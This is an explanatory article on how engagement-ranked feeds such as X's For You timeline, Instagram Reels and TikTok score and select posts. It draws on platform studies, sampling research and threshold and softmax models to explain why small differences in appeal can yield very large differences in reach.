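# Why engagement-ranked feeds turn small differences in appeal into large differences in reach

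## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what to show?

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media platform assembles for a person each time they open the app. Early feeds mostly put the newest posts first. An engagement-ranked feed instead orders posts by the engagement the platform predicts or has already recorded for each one. Engagement is any response the platform logs, such as watch time, a like, a comment or a share. TikTok's For You page, Instagram's Reels and the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter) all work broadly like this.

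Platforms rank by engagement largely because they can measure it immediately. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether people are still using the app next year, but neither goal helps a program choose the next post for one person. Engagement serves as a stand-in for those goals because the platform learns right away whether a viewer engaged with each post. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, made this argument in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

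### Three routes to an audience

Narayanan's essay describes three ways a post can reach viewers. Under subscription, a post goes to the people who follow its author. In a network, those followers can also pass the post on to their own followers, who can pass it on again. Under algorithmic recommendation, the platform shows the post to whoever it predicts will engage, and in the pure form of this model, the author's follower count makes no difference.

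The route a post takes to its viewers limits how large its audience can be. A post distributed by subscription can reach only the author's followers, while a recommended post can reach any user of the platform.

No large platform uses only one route, but over two decades the balance has shifted from subscription to networks and then towards recommendation. Twitter was almost purely a network until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok built its main feed on recommendation. The 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay described Facebook and Instagram as partway through the shift, and YouTube as a mix of subscription and recommendation, but mostly recommendation.

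In X's For You feed, posts from accounts the viewer follows and posts from strangers go into one pool, and a single model ranks them together, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the May 2026 guide to X's published code. Instagram's Reels also draws on both followed accounts and strangers, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, last updated in November 2025. Viewers who want only followed accounts, newest first, have to select that view. Following an account therefore gets its posts considered but no longer guarantees that they appear.

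### From thousands of posts to one screen

Suppose an account with 500 followers posts a short video about mending a bicycle chain. The platform builds a new feed each time somebody opens the app, and the video has to compete for a place in each one separately.

On Reels, the system first gathers videos that a viewer might want, either because the viewer follows the account or because the video resembles others they have recently engaged with. These videos form the candidate pool, the posts that compete for slots in that viewer's feed. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 100, because running every prediction model on every candidate would be slow and expensive. Other checks remove videos that break Instagram's rules or that Instagram will not recommend.

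The bicycle video gets a detailed assessment only at this stage. Meta says the main predictions its models make here include the chance that the viewer will comment, reshare the video, follow its author or reuse its audio. One model estimates how likely the viewer is to give up within three seconds, and another how likely they are to watch more of the video than 95% of the people who watched videos of the same length. Some inputs describe the viewer, such as which authors they have commented on in the past hour. Others describe how earlier viewers behaved, such as how many liked the video or skipped it within two seconds. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score for each of the about 100 videos and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

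X follows much the same plan, and outsiders can inspect more of it. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. It converts the viewer's history and each post into long lists of numbers, then keeps the posts whose lists best match the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and those containing words the viewer has muted. Finally, a larger model based on xAI's Grok estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of several actions (15 in the May 2026 guide).

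X's feed shows only a small fraction of the posts it considers. Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt X's 2023 system in simulation for *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that it considered about 1,500 candidates for each request. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the figure at about 1,700 in the 2025 code. The fullest walk-through of the code X released in August 2026 is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the program with the help of AI. By that account, X now gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35, or roughly one candidate in a hundred. The other 15 are spares in case a last safety check removes some of the chosen posts.

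X's ranking model scores each candidate separately. xAI designed it that way so that a post's score would not depend on which other posts were in the same batch. Whether the post appears, however, depends on how its score compares with that of the last candidate to get a slot. This selection threshold varies from viewer to viewer, so the bicycle video could get the same score for two people and appear only in the feed of the one with the weaker candidate pool.

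### The engagement score

For X, the calculation at the centre of all this is short enough to write on one line:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to annoy this viewer loses points. Meta publishes no formula or weights for Reels, but Narayanan's essay describes weighted averages of engagement signals as the general practice. Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments this way, while YouTube ranked by expected watch time.

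X chooses the weights and keeps changing them. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0 and that the system still adds everything up in the same way. Evidence for more recent weights is thin. The best available source is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model's help. Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like in the newest code and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", compared with −43.2 in August.

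As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. People missed this when they concluded from a report's weight of −234 in August that one report cancelled 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one is usually tiny, and without a large weight it would have no influence on the order.

The example below calculates the sum for two invented posts. It uses the weights given for August 2026 and the model's probability estimates for one viewer.

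| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4.00% | 0.0200 | 4.20% | 0.0210 |
| Reply | 5 | 1.00% | 0.0500 | 1.04% | 0.0520 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Score | | | 0.0484 | | 0.0514 |

This viewer is 5% more likely to like post B than post A, and 4% more likely to reply to it. The feed subtracts the same penalty from both posts' small totals, which slightly widens the percentage gap between them. B therefore scores about 6% higher and ranks above A.

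A small change in one prediction would reverse that order. If the model put the chance of "not interested" for post B at 0.06% instead of 0.05%, a difference of one viewer in ten thousand, B's score would fall to 0.0471 and A would rank higher.

X also adjusts the sum before ranking the posts. It multiplies the score by 0.75 when the viewer does not follow the author, which would take B from 0.0514 to 0.0386, well below A if A came from a followed account. It also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third less than half. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. X also makes a small allowance for little-seen posts by small accounts, which can lift one of them to around fifteenth place.

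Outsiders can follow this arithmetic but cannot run it for a real person, because X has not fully released the models that produce the probabilities. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the 2025 code where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the public version, and the ranking components were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published its weights and a small trained version of its model. The formula is also likely to keep changing. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

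### Appeal, reach and the gap between them

An impression is one showing of a post to one viewer. Reach is the number of people the platform shows the post to, so someone who scrolls past it three times adds three impressions but only one to its reach. Appeal is the chance that a viewer who sees the post engages with it, before any effect of its rank or visible popularity.

A post's appeal is how people would actually respond to it. Its score combines a model's predictions of that response with weights the company chose. An appealing post can score poorly because the predictions are wrong or because its viewers tend to respond in ways that carry little weight.

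Reach varies so widely that subtraction is of little use for comparing posts. One post may reach 200 people, another 20,000 and another 2 million. On a linear scale, the first two would nearly overlap at the bottom of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the three posts are evenly spaced. Logarithms also suit a process in which advantages multiply. If a post gains a fivefold advantage over its rival at one stage of distribution, a fourfold advantage at the next and another fivefold advantage at the third, it ends up with 100 times the audience, and the logarithms of the three factors add up to the logarithm of 100.

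The elasticity of reach puts the two comparisons together:

elasticity of reach = log (reach of B ÷ reach of A) ÷ log (appeal of B ÷ appeal of A)

An elasticity of 1 means that reach grows in proportion to appeal, so if 5% more viewers respond to B, 5% more people see it. An elasticity above 1 means the feed magnifies the difference. In a pure subscription feed, where every follower sees every post, the elasticity is 0 because appeal has no effect on who sees what.

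Suppose that 4.0% of the people who see post A like it, compared with 4.2% for post B, and that A reaches 2,000 people while B reaches 200,000. B is 1.05 times as appealing as A and reaches 100 times as many people. The elasticity of reach with respect to appeal is therefore log 100 ÷ log 1.05, or about 94. If the elasticity were 1, B would have reached 2,100 people.

An elasticity like 94 is sensitive to small errors, because when two posts are nearly equal in appeal, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero. If B's true appeal were 4.1%, the elasticity would be about 187. A's own audience is also too small to establish its appeal that precisely. With 2,000 viewers, chance alone moves the observed share of likes by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, twice the difference between the posts. If two posts had exactly the same appeal but very different reach, the elasticity would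 be undefined, since appeal could not explain any of the gap.

Gaps in reach of this size do occur. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2022 paper in which a TikTok account's most viewed video was, on average, 64 times as popular as its median one. That comparison does not measure how much more viewers liked the top video, and part of the gap may reflect a real difference in appeal. The question is how a feed could produce such a gap when videos differ in appeal by only a few per cent.

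Reach results from a feedback loop between the ranking and the people who respond to it, and the published formula describes only one pass through that loop. In the worked example, B's score was about 6% higher than A's, and nothing in the formula turns 6% into a hundredfold difference in reach. Raising a score by a given amount also doesn't raise the audience by the same amount. When Twitter's 2023 code showed that the company was raising the scores of paying subscribers' tweets, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet.

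## How unequal is reach on real platforms?

Masood, Kannan and colleagues found in *SILC* (2026) that about 20% of the videos TikTok recommended to 100 users had 80% of the views. The users donated their viewing histories from November 2023 to September 2024, which included 2.65 million different videos, and the researchers looked up how often people had played each one. They were studying caching, which keeps copies of videos on servers near viewers and saves more money when a few videos account for most of the watching.

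These figures count views, not reach, so they include repeat plays by the same person. Most outside research has to use views because platforms usually display them publicly and show reach only to the author.

Masood and colleagues say the play counts follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible version of the Pareto curve that economists use for wealth. Under an ordinary Pareto curve, the share of videos above a given number of views falls by the same factor each time that number goes up tenfold. The measured 80% is safer to rely on than the fitted curve, because the exponent they report, 1.62, would give the top fifth of videos only about 54% of the views under the ordinary Pareto formula they print with it.

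### Why viewing histories favour popular videos

A video appears in a viewing history only if somebody watched it, so one with a million views had about 25,000 times as many chances of appearing in the donated histories as one with 40 views. Of the videos in those histories, 23% had been watched by more than one of the 100 users. That would be very unlikely on a platform as large as TikTok if all videos had audiences of similar size.

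An invented platform shows how much this matters. Out of every 1,000 videos, 900 have 40 views, 90 have 1,000 and 10 have 100,000. The most viewed fifth has 97% of all the views. Suppose researchers pick views at random and list the video each viewer was watching. About 89% of the videos on their list will have 100,000 views, although such videos make up 1% of the platform. The median is 40 views on the platform but 100,000 on the list. The top fifth of the list has only about 23% of the views, because nearly every video on it has the same number of views.

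Collecting videos this way can never lower the median. Its effect on the top fifth's share depends on the full distribution, and for some distributions the list would look more unequal than the platform. The 80% figure therefore describes the videos TikTok's users come across and is a poor guide to how a typical upload does.

### Measuring the inequality

If ten posts get 1, 4, 10, 20, 35, 45, 85, 300, 1,500 and 8,000 views, the mean is 1,000 views but the median is 40.

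The top share is the percentage of all views that go to the most viewed posts. Here the top 10% is a single post with 80% of the views, and the top 20% has 95%.

The Gini coefficient takes every post into account. It is the average difference in views between two posts picked at random, allowing the same post twice, divided by twice the mean number of views. For these ten posts, the average difference is about 1,682, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.84. The coefficient would be 0 if all the posts had the same number of views. If one post had every view, it would be 0.9, the maximum for ten posts. With millions of posts, the maximum is practically 1.

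The Gini coefficient barely changes near that maximum, even when the top post's views increase greatly. If the top post had 80,000 views instead of 8,000, the coefficient would rise only from 0.84 to 0.89. Two platforms with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.97 can therefore have hits of very different sizes.

A log-log plot shows more of the detail. Its horizontal axis is the number of views and its vertical axis is the share of posts with more views than that, both on logarithmic scales. In the example, 70% of the posts have more than 10 views, 30% have more than 100 and 20% have more than 1,000. An ordinary Pareto curve would be a straight line on this plot.

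### Samples that include the videos nobody watched

To count unpopular videos, researchers need a way to find videos that does not depend on anyone having watched them. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address. Ethan Zuckerman's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began by trying random identifiers until some matched real videos. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues used this approach in *Dialing for Videos* (2023).

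The group now uses a quicker method. Because of a quirk in YouTube's search engine, searching for the first few characters of a video identifier returns public videos whose identifiers begin with those characters. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that the two methods produce similar samples.

*One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) used the quicker method to sample 246,381 videos between September 2023 and March 2024, then kept those that software could confidently identify as being in English, Spanish, Hindi or Russian.

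| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the sample | 33,772 | 10,446 | 17,142 | 7,031 |
| Median views | 38 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Mean views | 7,644 | 10,883 | 10,763 | 10,432 |
| Videos with no views | 3.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Videos with 10 views or fewer | 27.8% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| Videos with more than 10,000 views | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Share of views, top 10% of videos | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
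| Share of views, top 1% | 84.9% | 86.5% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| Share of views, top 0.1% | 54.1% | 53.7% | 78.6% | 58.7% |

The mean view count for English videos was about 200 times the median. In each language, more than a quarter of videos had 10 views or fewer, and the least-viewed nine-tenths had less than 2% of all views. The group's first sample, from 2022, had a similar distribution. IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats*, a summary of that work, reports that the 3.67% of videos with at least 10,000 views had 93.61% of all views.

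The bottom row of the table is less reliable than the others. The top 0.1% is 17 videos in the Hindi sample and seven in the Russian sample, so one hit more or less could change the figure a lot. Hindi also has the largest share for the top 1%, which is based on about 171 videos, so views are probably more concentrated in Hindi. The cause is unclear. The format may matter, since about 58% of the Hindi videos were Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, compared with 25% of the English ones. The videos' age may also matter, since half of the Hindi videos were uploaded in 2023 alone and many had little time to gather views.

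The English figures also supply the points for a log-log plot:

| Views | Videos with more than this | Factor by which the share fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.21% | |
| 100 | 35.26% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.14% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.67% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.86% | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 7.8 |

The factor grows from 2 to nearly 8, whereas it would stay constant if the plot were a straight line. The plot therefore bends downwards, although the last point depends on only about 37 videos. Several processes can produce a curve like this, and telling them apart requires formal tests.

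Researchers can also sample TikTok videos by guessing their identifiers. As Zheng and colleagues explain, part of each identifier encodes the second at which the video was posted, so researchers can fix a time and try many combinations for the rest. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) introduced a version of this method that recovers more than 99% of the posts from a chosen period. The study collected posts from one full hour, and from one minute of every hour of a day. These samples include videos that nobody watched, which are missing from donated viewing histories.

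### How the method of collection moves the curve

*Web Video in Numbers* (2017) gave a quite different picture of YouTube. It used a crawler, a program that finds videos by moving around a site automatically. The median video in its dataset had 3,161 views, and the mean was 65,125. Its authors expected little or no bias towards popular videos because the dataset included some with few or no views. But videos with no views made up only about 0.02% of it, compared with 3.6% or more in the later random samples.

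YouTube changed a good deal between the two studies, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly 80-fold difference in medians. Views also looked more evenly spread among the crawled videos. The most viewed 0.1% had 27% of the views, half the share of the top 0.1% in the random English sample.

For TikTok, even the choice of data-collection software matters. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran matching requests through three tools during August 2025: TikTok's Research API, an official service that lets approved researchers' programs request data; Pyktok, a free program; and Apify, a commercial service. Pyktok and Apify copy data from TikTok's website. The tools gave consistent results when the researchers requested the latest videos from a particular account, such as the Associated Press.

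Searches by keyword and hashtag worked less well. When Jeon and colleagues searched for terms such as "vaccine" and "news", the official API and Apify returned videos from different periods and with different levels of popularity. A plot of views for TikTok's vaccine videos would therefore depend on which tool collected them. The researchers doubt that any of these tools can deliver a truly random sample.

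Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, found that the Research API gave systematically lower view counts than manual collection, but higher comment and share counts.

Figures from companies that serve creators heavily over-represent successful accounts. TikTok posts by users of Metricool, an analytics firm, averaged 32,895 views in early 2026, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok content volume up nearly 80 percent in early 2026* (2026). These posts reached an average of 25,654 people, which works out to about 1.3 views per person. People who sign up for analytics software are usually trying to build an audience, and many already have one.

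In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman writes that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, a level that only about one video in 25 reaches. People who watch only what YouTube recommends are therefore unlikely to see the median video.

Random samples have their own drawback for studying feeds. Zheng and colleagues noticed that uploaders often seemed to want only to share something with a few people they knew. Those videos would get few views under any ranking system, so a random sample probably overstates the inequality among posts meant to reach strangers. The ideal sample would contain every post of that kind, including the failures, but no public data identify them.

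### Posts and accounts

Inequality between posts can be extreme even when there is none between accounts. Suppose three accounts publish ten videos each, and each account has nine videos with 40 views and one with 10,000. The three hits have 97% of the views, but every account has the same total. If one account had published all three hits among its ten videos, inequality between posts would be unchanged, but that account would have 97% of the views.

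The best-known figure for X comes from a 2022 analysis of Twitter by Lazovich and colleagues, which measured inequality among accounts. They calculated Gini coefficients per user and always found them above 0.95. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy cite this figure in their 2025 comparison of feeds for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and conclude that X was significantly more unequal than YouTube. They judged YouTube from the Massachusetts group's first random sample.

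The later YouTube samples make that conclusion doubtful. If the English videos are split into the bottom 90%, the next 9%, the next 0.9% and the top 0.1%, and every video is assigned its group's average number of views, the Gini coefficient is 0.96. Differences within each group make the real coefficient higher. Since one figure compares users and the other compares videos, they can't be used to determine which platform is more unequal.

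The largest datasets on YouTube accounts count subscribers. vidIQ (2026), a company that sells tools to creators, found a median of 508 subscribers among 61 million channels with at least one subscriber. The true median is probably lower, because large lists tend to miss small channels first and vidIQ's data seem to leave out tens of millions of the 106 million channels listed in *TubeCensus* (2026). *TubeCensus* also tends to miss small channels, because it relies on the Internet Archive, which saves their pages less often.

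Channels on that list had an average of 46 videos each. An account's total audience depends on both how much it posts and how well each post does, so an account that posts often can reach a large total audience without a hit.

Earnings are another way to compare accounts. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) uses purchased data on creators' monthly earnings from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. The data cover March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, and the study includes only creators who relied on a single platform to find their audience. Those who used YouTube earned a median of $47 a month and a mean of $250, and the top earner made $87,802. On Instagram, the median was $59 and the top earner made $60,391. Twitter had the highest median of the social platforms, at $72, and its top earner made $169,106.

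Strauss and colleagues also fitted a power law, the family of curves that includes the Pareto, to each platform's earnings. A lower exponent means more inequality. In the most recent data, the exponents were 1.80 for YouTube, 1.84 for Instagram, 1.93 for Twitch and 1.94 for Facebook. The researchers take these results as a sign that recommendation systems favour creators who are already popular. They cannot test that idea directly because they have no data on what any feed showed to anyone.

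The earnings data exclude everyone who made $10 a month or less, which is one reason the mean for YouTube creators is only about five times the median. Many of the largest earners do not disclose their income, so the researchers estimated it from other information, such as the number of paying members. Patreon income also depends on persuading viewers to leave the platform and pay, which is much easier for some kinds of creator than for others.

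### View counts and appeal

These distributions don't measure how appealing the posts were. To measure appeal, researchers would need to know how many people saw each post, including those who scrolled past, and platforms rarely publish that number. A YouTube video with 38 views may be dull, or it may be a good video that the feed showed to almost nobody.

Likes are a poor measure of a typical video's appeal because there are so few of them. Of the English-language videos that McGrady and colleagues sampled, 46% had no likes at all. If each view had a 4.0% chance of producing a like, a video would have a 21% chance of having no likes after 38 views. With a 4.2% chance per view, that figure would be 20%, so nobody could tell the two videos apart by looking at their public counts.

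When a video has a million views, chance hardly affects the share of viewers who like it. But on an engagement-ranked feed, many of those viewers saw the video because a model predicted that they would respond to it. The share who like it may therefore be much higher than it would be among people who were never shown it.

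## How can ranking alone turn a small gap in appeal into a large gap in reach?

If a platform predicted every viewer's response perfectly and hid how popular each post already was, neither luck nor popularity feedback, in which past engagement raises exposure, would affect who sees what. Some posts would still reach many times as many people as others, because each feed has only a few slots and a post that narrowly misses one gets no audience there.

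### The threshold model

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Each post has a general appeal, a, which counts equally with every viewer. Each viewer also has a personal taste for the post, z, and the feed adds the two together:

score = a + z

Taste follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and is also the unit for general appeal. For an average post, a is 0. A post that is half a standard deviation better gets an extra 0.5 from everybody, whatever their taste.

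The feed shows the post to a viewer if the score exceeds the selection threshold, t, which the model treats as the same for everybody. The post therefore reaches the people whose taste for it is greater than t − a:

reach = number of viewers × Q(t − a)

Q(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above x.

Take a platform with 10 million users whose feeds show an average post to 1 viewer in 10,000. That puts t at about 3.72.

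| General appeal | Taste a viewer needs | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.22 | 120 |
| 0 (average) | 3.72 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.62 | 1,480 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 430,000 |

A post half a standard deviation better than average reaches about 6 times as many people. One a standard deviation better reaches 33 times as many, and one two standard deviations better reaches about 430 times as many.

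The extra half point is far too small to bring the post to most of the 10 million users. It adds the 5,400 or so whose taste for the post lies between 3.22 and 3.72. They outnumber the original 1,000 because a bell curve thins out very quickly that far from its centre.

The effect depends on slots being scarce. If the feeds had room to show an average post to half of all viewers, t would be 0. The post that is half a standard deviation better would then reach 69% of viewers, only 1.4 times as many as the average post.

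Reach also depends on a post's appeal relative to competing posts. If every post's appeal rose by half a standard deviation, the number of slots would not change, so the threshold would rise by the same amount and no post would reach more people than before.

### Why equal steps in appeal multiply reach

The height of the bell curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Far from the centre, the share of the distribution above x is roughly that height divided by x. Dividing the share above t − a by the share above t gives an approximate formula for how many times as many people the better post reaches:

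ratio of reach ≈ e^(ta − a²/2) × t ÷ (t − a)

For a post half a standard deviation better than average, the approximation gives 6.5, and the exact figure is 6.4. For one standard deviation, it gives 34 instead of 33. For two, it gives about 500, which is too high because a threshold of 1.72 is no longer far out in the tail.

When a is small, the ratio is close to e^(ca), where c is slightly larger than t. If t is 3.72, c is 3.96, so each extra tenth of a standard deviation multiplies reach by roughly 1.5, and an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations doubles it.

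The a²/2 in the formula slows this growth for very appealing posts. The first standard deviation above average multiplies reach by 33, but the second multiplies it by only 13.

### Which gaps are small?

A standard deviation of taste is a large difference. To compare it with the like rates that platforms record, suppose a person would like a post whenever their score for it is above 1.75. If the platform showed an average post to everybody, 4.0% would like it. The table compares better posts with this average post.

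| General appeal | Users who would like it | Likes, relative to average | Users who would prefer it to an average post | Reach, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 4.2% | 1.05 | 51% | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 1.2 | 53% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 2.6 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 23% | 5.7 | 76% | 33 |
| 2 | 60% | 15 | 92% | 430 |

An advantage of 0.1 or less is small, since users choosing between the two posts would split about 53 to 47. An advantage of 0.5 is substantial, since more than twice as many people would like the better post, and advantages of 1 and 2 are very large. The 33-fold and 430-fold differences in reach are therefore poor examples of a feed magnifying a small gap.

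The top row matches posts A and B in the earlier example. Here B reaches about 9% more people than A, so the elasticity of reach is about 1.8. Ranking magnifies the gap, but if A reached 2,000 people, B would reach about 2,190, far fewer than the 200,000 it reached in the example.

In this model, B would need an advantage of about 1.4 standard deviations to reach a hundred times as many people as A. At that level, 36% of all users would like B.

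### More uniform tastes

Those figures apply to a feed that predicts every difference in taste between viewers. Real feeds predict only some of these differences. The less predicted tastes vary between viewers, the more a small advantage in general appeal increases reach.

If predicted tastes vary half as much, the same advantage equals twice as many standard deviations, so a post that was 0.5 standard deviations ahead is now 1 ahead. If an average post still reaches 1 viewer in 10,000, the better post reaches 33 times as many people as the average one, instead of 6.4 times as many.

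The same change affects posts A and B. Their like rates among all users stay at 4.0% and 4.2%, but the feed can see less of what distinguishes one viewer from the next:

| Spread of predicted tastes, relative to actual tastes | B's reach relative to A's |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.09 |
| One half | 1.2 |
| One tenth | 2.4 |
| About one sixtieth | 100 |

Ranking alone can therefore turn a 5% difference in likes into a hundredfold difference in reach, but only if the feed scores each post the same way for nearly every viewer. That could happen because viewers have the same tastes, or because the platform has too little data to tell their tastes apart. The extreme case is a list that puts posts in the same order for everyone, such as a page of trending posts.

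### Larger candidate pools

When more posts compete for the same number of slots, the selection threshold rises. The next table shows how this changes the advantage of a better post, again assuming that taste has a standard deviation of 1.

| General appeal | Average post shown to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times the reach | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
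| 1 | 9.2 | 33 | 87 |
| 2 | 37 | 430 | 2,900 |

On X, a post's chance of appearing in a given stranger's feed is usually much lower than 1 in 100, because most posts never become candidates for that feed.

For small gaps, the size of the pool makes only a modest difference. If slots become 10,000 times scarcer, the advantage of a post that is 0.1 ahead grows from 1.3 times the reach to 1.6 times.

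*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) applies the same mathematics to markets. In its model, each shopper buys from whichever firm offers the best combination of personal taste and price, so a price cut works exactly as extra general appeal does here. In equilibrium, the markup (price minus production cost) is the inverse of the proportional gain in customers from a small price cut. A low markup therefore means a small advantage wins many extra customers.

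Gabaix and colleagues found that when tastes are normally distributed, raising the number of firms from 10 to 1,000 roughly halves the markup, so a small advantage has about twice the effect. With a million firms, it has about three times the effect it has with 10.

That result depends on tastes being normally distributed. If tastes are uniformly distributed, and so have an upper limit, the effect of a small advantage grows in proportion to the number of firms. If they are exponentially distributed, which makes extreme tastes more common than under a normal distribution, the number of firms doesn't change the effect. If they follow a Pareto distribution, which makes extreme tastes much more common, the effect shrinks as the number of firms grows.

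The effect of a slight improvement depends on the gap between a shopper's favourite and the runner-up. With normally distributed tastes, that gap shrinks as the number of options grows, so a slight improvement changes more people's choices. With Pareto-distributed tastes, the gap widens, and a slight improvement to a rival changes very little because the favourite is usually so far ahead.

Gabaix and colleagues regard the normal distribution as a natural benchmark because many small, separate influences on a person's taste add up to something close to it. Tastes for some subjects may not follow that distribution. For example, most people have no interest in a video about mending a bicycle chain, but a few are looking for one. Finding those few people could matter more for such a video than slightly improving its general appeal.

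### When the feed selects partly at random

The threshold model always gives the slot to the higher score. Many models of recommendation use the softmax function instead, which turns scores into probabilities. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, use it to represent exposure and note that YouTube has used the same formula directly. If one slot is available, post i's chance of getting it is:

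P(i) = e^(score of i ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(score of j ÷ τ)

The denominator sums over every candidate j. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly the selection favours high scores. Hron and colleagues use it to represent several things at once, including the platform's random exploration, viewers' unpredictable behaviour and the attention that lower-ranked posts still receive.

Dividing post B's chance by post A's cancels the sum:

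P(B) ÷ P(A) = e^((score of B − score of A) ÷ τ)

At a temperature of 1, if B scores 0.05 more than A, it is 1.05 times as likely as A to get the slot. At a temperature of 0.05 it is 2.7 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is 148 times as likely. At zero, the post with the highest score always gets the slot, while at an infinite temperature every candidate has the same chance.

The other candidates do not appear in that ratio, so a larger pool lowers both posts' chances by the same proportion. This matches one of the cases Gabaix and colleagues studied. Choosing the highest score gives the softmax probabilities if tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks at about the same rate as that of an exponential distribution.

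If every viewer responds to a given post in the same way and the feed scores each post by the logarithm of its appeal, then under the softmax the ratio of two posts' chances is the ratio of their appeal raised to the power 1/τ. The elasticity of reach is therefore exactly 1/τ. At a temperature of 1, reach is proportional to appeal. An elasticity of 94, like that of the earlier posts A and B, requires a temperature of about 0.011.

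A low temperature has a different effect if viewers disagree. If half of them prefer A and half prefer B, then at zero temperature each post fills every slot shown to the viewers who prefer it, and the two have equal reach. One post can fill every slot on the platform only if every viewer prefers it.

Some systems combine both kinds of score. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a TikTok-style feed that applies a softmax to scores based on the user's past engagement, how long they had watched similar content, and each item's popularity among other users. The popularity term is the same for everyone, so giving it more weight makes different people's scores more alike.

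### Rosen's superstars

Economists tried to explain a similar pattern in pay long before ranked feeds existed. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers earn so much more than those just below them, even though most of the audience would notice at most minor differences.

Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, explains that Rosen's answer combined two features of these markets. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent; hearing several mediocre singers does not make up for missing a great one. Second, technology lets a few performers serve the entire market. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people ever heard might have been a local one, but recordings put that singer in competition with Enrico Caruso.

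Feeds have both features. Showing a video to another million people costs its creator nothing, and a viewer who spends a minute on a dull video cannot spend that minute on a better one.

In *Substitution and Superstars*, Perri (2014) argues that Rosen's model does not need imperfect substitution. In Perri's reading, total earnings rise ever faster with talent because more talented people produce more.

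Michele Boldrin and David Levine developed a version in which superstars emerge even under perfect competition. As Clement describes it, cheaper copying at first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate. Further improvements crowd out the least efficient entertainers, and eventually the superstar takes the whole market. This resembles a feed that gives every user the same scores and has a temperature of zero.

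Rosen's account assumes that buyers can recognize even a slightly better performer and broadly agree on who is better. Personalized feeds weaken the second assumption, since the best video for one viewer may not interest another. Feeds also differ in price, because a star who charges more loses some customers to cheaper, lesser performers, while the most appealing post usually costs viewers no more than any other.

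### Position within the feed

In the models so far, every slot is equally valuable, but people pay more attention to some slots than to others. The position effect is the extra attention a post gets because of its place in the feed.

Part of this effect comes from people closing the app. If one viewer in ten leaves after each post, 39% of those who see the first post will see the tenth, and fewer than 3% will see the thirty-fifth. A post placed near the bottom therefore loses most of its possible reach, even though it was included in the feed.

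Even a perfect ranking has to put one post above another when the two are almost equally good. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out that this can turn a small difference in value into a large difference in what producers get for their work.

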